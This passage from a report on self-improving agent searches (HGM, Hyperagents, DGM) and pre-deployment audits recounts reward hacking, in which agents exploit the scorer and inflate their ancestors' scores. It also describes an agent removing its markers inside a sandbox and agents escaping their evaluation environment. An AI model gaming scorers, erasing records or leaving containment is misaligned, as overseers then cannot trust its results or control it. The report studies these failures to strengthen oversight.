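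The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

```
clade score = tests passed by the agent and all its descendants
              / tests taken by the agent and all its descendants
```

Suppose two agents have two children each, and every agent takes 60 tests:

| | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Clade score |
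|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 20 and 22 of 60 | 72 / 180 = 40% |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 33 and 36 of 60 | 93 / 180 = 52% |

A has the better score of its own, but HGM is more likely to build on B. HGM draws a random value for each agent from a range around the agent's clade score, then picks the agent with the highest value. The range narrows as test results accumulate, so lineages with few tests still have a chance of being picked. HGM also assigns tests one at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent early.

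Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 for their measure, after leaving out the branch that contained the best descendant. These correlations are weighted towards agents with more test results. With equal weights, the measure has a much smaller advantage on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.406 for the DGM's measure.

With a budget of 800 test attempts, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. HGM had a clearer advantage in computation, using 517 processor-hours to the DGM's 1,231, partly because it tests and modifies agents in parallel. In a longer search on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the best agent from that search on the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that are not in SWE-bench Verified.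 It solved 40.1% of them, about 11 tasks more than the starting agent, which solved 34.8%.

HGM's agents can't change the search rules or the model's weights, though Wang and colleagues see editing the weights as an ambitious next step. They warn that an agent able to rewrite itself may change in unexpected ways, and they ran every agent fully sandboxed.

When a search selects agents by their descendants' results, an agent that exploits the scorer can also raise its ancestors' scores. If one of A's children used an exploit to pass all 60 tests instead of 20, A's clade score would rise to 112 / 180, or 62%. The search would then favour A over B, even though A's own code has no fault. Undoing this requires both removing the child from the archive and removing its results from the scores of all its ancestors.

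### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM's assumption is even weaker outside programming, since an agent that learns to write better poems doesn't become better at editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent rewrite the procedure that improves it. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. No separate model diagnoses failures, and the meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

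The researchers ran each method five times on two tasks outside programming. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The scores are medians on held-out tests:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
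| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain there came from learning the format. The lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant. Hyperagents can evidently replace the manual customisation, but these results don't show that they improve on it.

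Another experiment tested more directly whether the meta agent had become better at improving agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents from earlier runs and had them improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent started from the original task agent and had 50 rounds to improve it, but could not change its own code. The median improvement was 0.620 with these meta agents and 0.0 with the original meta agent.

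That is strong evidence of a better improver, but a wrong output format had again kept the starting score at zero, so the experiment may mostly measure how quickly a meta agent fixes the format. When meta agents could also edit themselves and had 200 rounds, searches from the transferred agents had a head start from the earlier runs. They reached 0.640, while searches from the original agent reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

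The transferred agents had features that nobody had asked for, such as a memory file and a tool for comparing scores across rounds. In one run, after a change to the prompt led an agent to accept 94% of papers, the agent noted in its memory file that the change had overcorrected and that it planned to use stricter criteria. Such notes can help a reviewer follow the changes. But the agent writes the notes and can edit the code that stores them, so they can't replace a record that it can't alter.

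In the main experiments, the agent could not change the scorer, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds or the way parents were selected. A side experiment started with random parent selection and let the newest agent rewrite the selection rule. The agents soon adopted a standard method that favours high scores but adds a bonus for agents with few children. The average score across both tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. None of these differences was significant. Letting agents rewrite the selection rule still matters for oversight, because a fault in the rule can affect every lineage in the archive.

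The three systems draw the boundary as follows:

| Part of the system | DGM | HGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to change | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, except in the side experiment |
| Tasks and scorer | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

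### How far sandboxes and records help

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, monitored their scores and code changes, and kept the full lineage for review. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also blocked general network access, hid the test tasks from the agents, and logged and published every prompt, tool call and code change.

The edits that led to the DGM's best SWE-bench agent fill about 14 printed pages, and the search produced roughly six agents a day, so people can read the records at this scale. A reviewer would fall far behind a search that produced thousands of agents. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce internal logic that people can't follow. A lineage shows which lines changed, but the combined effect of many changes can be hard to predict even when each one is easy to read.

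A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do during the search, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. Agent 114 removed its markers while running in one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about hiding the test tasks, which stops agents from seeing the answers but not from exploiting the training score. Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, during an evaluation rather than a program search, OpenAI agents left the environment meant to contain them, which METR linked mainly to an interest in how the scorer worked.

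The case for these safeguards is therefore good for small research runs but weaker for larger ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect that the safeguards may become strained or infeasible as these systems grow more capable. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring one remedy, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it. This part would also need a source of information that the agent can't edit, as the missing markers showed.

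Some newer agents leave less time for review. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. A reviewer can read the record afterwards, but the agent has already used the changed tools.

### Whether improvement accelerates

If each agent were better than its parent at making improvements, progress could speed up. A rising benchmark score can't establish this, because a search with a fixed improver also produces one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate several claims that papers on self-improvement tend to run together. The table sets four of them beside the closest results from the systems above:

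| Claim | Test that would support it | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better | Compare it with the starting agent on tasks unused in the search | HGM's agent solved 40.1% of new tasks, the starting agent 34.8% |
| The gain is repeatable | Run the whole search at least twice and test each result on such tasks | Hyperagents, with five runs per method |
| The improver is better | Give the old and new improvers the same starting agent and budget | Hyperagents, with gains of 0.620 and 0.0 in mathematics grading |
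| Improvement accelerates | Repeat the previous test over time and find growing gains | None |

The Hyperagents comparison matched the number of rounds but not the compute used per round, so even that test was not fully controlled. The DGM's comparison with a fixed improver is weaker evidence for the third claim because it compares the final results of two whole searches, and by then the improvers were working on different agents.

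Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, of which 90 describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these 90, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used for selection, but only 22% reran the full search at least twice and tested the results independently. Twenty-six studies claimed that their system became better at making improvements. Most of these reported some related comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later version of the system identical starting points and matched budgets. These figures describe what researchers tested and reported, so they don't show that the other systems failed to get better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey by Wu and colleagues, which concludes that evidence for persistent and compounding improvement is limited.

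Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursion and argues that every form depends on a reliable signal of improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which that signal failed. A model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, suggesting steady progress, while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

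Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the scorer never changed. They propose letting the tasks, the scorer and the search strategy evolve along with the agent. That might extend the gains, but it would also let the agent alter the scorer. Scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable unless a separate test stayed fixed.

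## Auditing a program or scaffold before deployment

An audit is the set of checks used to decide whether to deploy the program or scaffold that a search selected. Auditors can spend days on this one candidate, which would take too long for every candidate in a search with thousands. The search also can't have adapted to checks that weren't part of it. Rerunning the search until a winner passes would lose this second advantage, because the audit would then become part of the selection.

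Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes stating both the claim that the evidence supports and the stronger claim that it doesn't support for every result. An auditor might write that the new program agrees with the old one on 10,000 random inputs, but that the evidence doesn't show they agree on all inputs. This is a practical way to report an audit, though Li presents it as a conceptual framework and doesn't test whether it prevents mistakes.

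### A mathematical object

The basic check is for a second person to write an independent checker from the problem statement, without copying the search's scorer. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, a pass establishes that the object tested meets the conditions as written. The second person and the scorer's author could still both have misread the problem.

A checker can't settle a claim about infinitely many cases, which needs a proof. The finite-field Kakeya problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* shows how far automated proof could take the researchers. Take a grid of points whose coordinates run from 0 to p - 1, with arithmetic modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such sets for many primes. In three dimensions, one of its constructions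 has this size whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4:

```
p^3/4 + 7p^2/8 - 1/8
```

Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas of this kind from the programs and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5, both the formula and a direct count of the published set give 53 of the 125 points. Such matches make an error less likely, but they don't cover untested primes. To be certain, the researchers used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate one proof into Lean, a formal language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. A person then doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, but still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim.

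This failed in four dimensions. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, which could formalise a proof only if Lean's mathematical library already contained the necessary steps. The formula also gave the size only up to an error term of order p^(3/2), so the researchers couldn't test it against computed sizes. They checked the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand.

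The limit may have changed since 2025. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among the recent achievements of AI agents.

### A program that people will keep using

Passing the search's own tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. Ye and colleagues cite an audit of code for graphics processors that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the programs an optimisation system had accepted. That rate comes from one system, but it is a good reason to audit. The main checks establish different things:

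| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and its lineage | A reader found no fault | Faults that look harmless | Caught faults that scorers missed; no error rate |
| Removing unneeded edits | The remaining code is enough for the tested results | Cases outside the tests | Untested as an audit step |
| Comparison with a trusted program on fresh inputs | The two agree on those inputs | Rare inputs | Caught faults; no error rate |
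| Security and dependency checks | No known weakness or banned package | Unknown weaknesses | Untested for discovered code |
| Proof of equivalence | Same output on every input | Speed, and errors in the original | Measured on 189 functions and 17 applications |
| Limited release with rollback | The program works on part of the real workload | Rare or slow failures | Untested for discovered code |

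Reading a program's code can reveal a fault that every run of the scorer would repeat. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for cache rules, which decide what a computer keeps in fast storage. Each rule had to report how much extra memory it used, and the simulator relied on that figure. Manual inspection showed that all fifty rules under-reported it. The scorer had measured an improvement of 3% to 5.1% over discarding the oldest item first, but the comparison was unfair because the new rules used memory that the simulator didn't count.

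The lineage of a winning program is often short enough to read. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, each with 100 rounds, the median chain from the starting program to the winner had a depth of 4 for programming contests and 6 for mathematics, though AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result needed 15 edits. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. A reviewer can therefore save time by comparing the first and last programs, then using the lineage to explain any puzzling lines.

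*Removing unneeded edits* leaves less code to review:

```
for each change the search made, newest first:
    undo it and run all the tests
    if no result gets worse, leave it out
```

A safeguard for a rare input may look useless because no test triggers it, so the auditor should remove only code that the search added, and should read each piece before deleting it. Two changes can also serve as backups for each other, so either one looks unnecessary while the other is in place.

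*Comparison with a trusted program* suits a search for faster code because the slower original already gives the right answers. *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels* (2025) reports that four language models each modified a program that renders three-dimensional scenes, and that none of the four versions remained equivalent to the original.

Agreement on random inputs can't rule out a rare fault. If a program fails on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. The auditor should also test extreme and unusual inputs, along with sizes that the search never tried, as Gallego did with kernels.

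For some problems, software can check every answer while the program is in use. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) limits its search to programs whose results are easy to check. Its example is SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The software can test the proposed values by substituting them into the formula, and call a trusted solver if they fail. An answer that no solution exists is harder to check.

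*Security checks* matter more when the search can add outside code. Google Cloud recommends static analysis (examining code without running it), a security review, compliance checks and a supply-chain check of any outside services. It does not report how many faults these steps catch.

Data from Pelleriti and colleagues suggest that dependencies deserve particular attention. Edits that added an external dependency had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score, the highest ratio among their nine types of edit. The ratio is based on 104 edits labeled by a language model. The model's labels generally agreed well with people's, but external dependencies were the one type it labeled badly. Comparing the packages that the old and new programs import is a more reliable way to find added dependencies, and it needs no model.

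### Proving that two programs agree

A proof of equivalence covers the rare inputs that testing misses. Ye and colleagues had agents write a faster version of a function in Lean together with a proof that it always returns the same result as the original:

```
for every input x:   f(x) = f'(x)
```

Here f is the original and f' is the replacement. The original program serves as the description of correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a separate one. The replacement also inherits any error in the original.

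The agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 of the 189 functions in the Verina benchmark. The geometric mean speed-up was 1.85 times, but the median was only 1.12, so a few large gains raised the average. A language-model search can change the algorithm and still pass this check. For example, one replacement turned a slow recursive search into dynamic programming, which stores intermediate results.

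Real software is harder because little of it is written in Lean. The researchers built a tool, Aqueduct, that translates programs into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. Across 17 translated applications, agents proved 92 replacement functions that were faster than the Lean translations. Measured against those translations, the replacements sped up 47 of 51 realistic uses, and the average speed-up across all 51 was 1.12 times. Only 15 of the 92 functions ran faster than the original code, so most companies would not yet gain speed by switching.

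The proofs show that each replacement agrees with the Lean translation, but the researchers checked the translation against the original application only by testing. They also excluded functions that read files, use the network or call code in other languages.

A proof can also make a specialised program safe to use. If g is a fast version that works only when some condition P holds, a guard can call the original in all other cases:

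```
h(x) = g(x)   if P(x) holds
h(x) = f(x)   otherwise
```

The agent then has to prove only that g and f agree whenever P holds. Gallego found kernels that were fitted to their tests. A guard like this would have prevented their wrong answers but not their slowdowns, because checking P takes time on every call.

Automatic tools that work directly on compiled code avoid the translation into Lean, but their results are often inconclusive. Alive2 compares programs in the intermediate code that a widely used family of compilers produces. According to Ye and colleagues, it accepted only 38.2% of the test programs from one language-model optimiser. Some of the rest may be correct programs that it couldn't handle. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) still relies on tests for this kind of checking. It suggests Alive2 for the intermediate code, and notes that comparing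 C with the final assembly code would need more sophisticated methods.

### How Google checked its own discoveries

Google uses several of AlphaEvolve's results in its data centres and chips. All public information about how Google checked them comes from the company.

The most widely used result is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines. The rule ranks the machines that could take a job:

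```
cpu      = processor time the job needs / processor time free on the machine
mem      = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
priority = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

A job that would take half of each resource scores -3, and one that would take 80% of the processor time and 20% of the memory scores -5.25. The rule therefore gives higher scores to machines where the job would use both resources in similar proportions, so one is less likely to run out while the other sits idle. An auditor can also see from the code that a job needing no memory would cause a division by zero, and would ask whether such jobs exist. Novikov and colleagues list readable code among the advantages of this solution, and the company says it was a reason for choosing AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network.

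The search scored candidates in a simulator built on past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen, deployed it across its whole fleet and measured the effect. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and that by May 2025 it had been in use for over a year. The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't by itself send a job to an unsuitable machine.

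These checks are sensible, and the measurement after release is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on the simulator. However, the account doesn't mention a limited release or a rollback plan, or explain how Google separated the rule's effect from that of other changes in its fleet.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit, Google's AI processor. The proposal had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods", which they don't name, and Google says its chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google's standard design software independently found the same simplification. This is evidence that the change was correct, but it also means the chip would probably have had the improvement without AlphaEvolve.

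The company used stricter checks when the search changed low-level code for FlashAttention, which performs a core calculation in language models. It compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and it says human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Outsiders can't tell how this compares with a machine-checked proof without seeing the experts' proof or method.

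### A scaffold and the model inside it

Proving equivalence rarely makes sense for a scaffold, because a scaffold is usually meant to change the answers. The auditor starts by listing the models it calls, its tools, the files and network addresses it can reach, its passwords and its stored memory. The auditor then removes whatever the job doesn't need and enforces limits on what remains from outside the scaffold's own code.

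An inventory shows what the scaffold can reach, but it doesn't show how the scaffold will use that access. In the MaMa study, most targeted attacks on the original travel planner succeeded even though each agent had only the tools it needed. Limiting permissions is good practice, but auditors also have to test how the scaffold behaves.

Those tests need the exact model that the finished product will use. Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, compared methods of searching for scaffolds on ARC puzzles, with three different models running the scaffolds:

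| Model running the scaffold | ADAS | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.1% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 8.3% |

GRAFT, the paper's own method, did better with two models and worse with the third. The model that writes the scaffolds also affects the results. ADAS scored 51.6% on a programming task with one such model and 24.2% with another. These results compare whole searches, and Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't show whether a finished scaffold transfers to a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold did transfer, but it helped one new model about four times as much as another.

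To test safety, the auditor should send the same harmful and harmless requests to the model alone and through the scaffold, and report results for harmful and harmless requests separately. If both setups refuse near 90% of 100 harmful requests, the difference between their refusal rates has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 500 harmful requests, the margin falls to about 4 points.

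Any change to the model, prompts, code, tools or permissions should trigger a retest. Even one line can matter. In Shao and colleagues' work, the instruction to assess a project's safety made a difference. A scaffold that stores memories can change without anyone editing it, so it also needs regular retests. No study has measured how often these are needed.

### One scaffold from search result to decision

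One scaffold from the GRAFT paper can serve as a worked case. It answers questions from CRUXEval-I, in which an agent sees a Python function and an output and must find an input that produces it. One model, gpt-oss-120b, designed the scaffold, which runs on a smaller one, Qwen3-8B. Suppose a software company wants to use it to suggest test cases, and sets these stopping conditions before looking at the results:

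1. **Fix the version.** The company records the scaffold's code, the exact model version and the test questions. It stops if it can't obtain all of them, because later results might then describe a different system.

2. **Confirm the gain.** It stops unless the 95% interval for the gain over the best hand-made agent lies entirely above 10 points. The scaffold solved 68.0% of the 672 test questions and the hand-made agent 41.5%, so the gain is 26.5 points, give or take about 5. The scaffold passes. A rival scaffold from AFlow solved 64.1%, which is too close to say which of the two is better.

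3. **Look for a simpler explanation.** It stops if a small repair to the hand-made agent does about as well, and uses the repaired agent instead. The hand-made agents often found the right values but returned them in the wrong form, and this error caused three to five of the six failures in each sample shown to the designing model. Later edits reported the number and order of the function's arguments, banned the faulty form and finally unpacked the answer automatically. The best hand-made agent failed 56.2% of the validation questions. If half of those failures were errors of form and a repair fixed all of them, accuracy would rise by 28 points, almost exactly the scaffold's gain on those questions. The company would have to run this comparison itself, since the paper doesn't report one.

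4. **Check permissions.** It stops if the scaffold has any access that the job doesn't require. Suggesting an input requires calls to the model, but no internet access or permission to change files. If the company wants to run the function on the suggested input, it can do so in a separate sandbox.

5. **Test safety.** It stops if the refusal rate for harmful requests falls by more than 5 points compared with the model alone. The workflow that lost its refusals in Shao and colleagues' study would have failed here by a wide margin, with or without the added safety instruction. The GRAFT paper reports no such test for its scaffold.

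6. **Release to a few users.** The company keeps the old system ready and switches back after any serious failure, or if users reject more suggestions than before. Even 300 runs without a serious failure leave room for a true rate of about 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. A wider release therefore still needs monitoring.

The company should wait to deploy the scaffold, based on the published evidence. The scaffold clearly beats the hand-made agents, but the company still has to test the simpler repair, inspect the permissions and measure refusals. If the company later replaces Qwen3-8B, it should return to the second stage, because even the performance gain was measured only with that model.

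### Who should review the result

The person who wrote the scorer is a poor choice as sole auditor because they can easily overlook the same condition again. The same applies to models. For *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used Gemini models to help write the editable code and the scorers, and to summarise the runs. AlphaEvolve's candidates also come from Gemini, so one family of models contributed to the answers, the tests and the reports. This was exploratory mathematics, and Bérczi based the conclusions on separate analysis. A company using the same arrangement for a program it plans to deploy would need an outside reviewer.

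A reviewing model from another family may help if it misses different faults, but there is little direct evidence that models overlook more faults in code from similar models. Available figures show that model reviewers make many mistakes. Ye and colleagues cite a system combining a formal checking tool and a language-model judge, with a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%, which suggests that it passed about a third of the rewrites it should have rejected. On the easier task of labelling edits by type, the model used by Pelleriti and colleagues gave exactly the same labels as a person for 74.5% of 200 edits. Model reviewers are useful for pointing people to suspicious passages, but their approval alone shouldn't be enough for a release.

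Bérczi's runs typically lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates, which would take a reviewer over 400 hours to read at five minutes each. Bérczi instead relied on the Gemini summaries to spot mistakes and dead ends, and closed loopholes in the scorers between runs. The summaries evidently helped, but the paper doesn't report how often faults were missed, and someone reading only the summaries wouldn't notice an exploit they left out.

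Reading only the winner and its lineage takes far less time. A lineage of six edits, at 20 minutes each, takes two hours to review. A company that finished 50 searches a week would still need 100 hours of review each week, or two to three full-time people. Machine-checked proofs scale better, because the reviewer reads the statement and the computer checks the proof, however long it is.

### Rules and official guidance

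No law or official standard appears to have been written specifically for programs or scaffolds found by automated search. General rules on safety, privacy or product quality presumably apply to them as they do to human-written code.

Google Cloud's advice on scorers is the closest developer guidance. It includes the security and compliance checks described above, and validation on separate data when a search tunes an agent's scaffold. The advice is not legally binding, and it covers testing during the search more than the decision to release. Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend considering misuse and performance under realistic conditions before deployment, with human oversight suited to the application. They don't set a pass mark, so each organisation has to choose its own.
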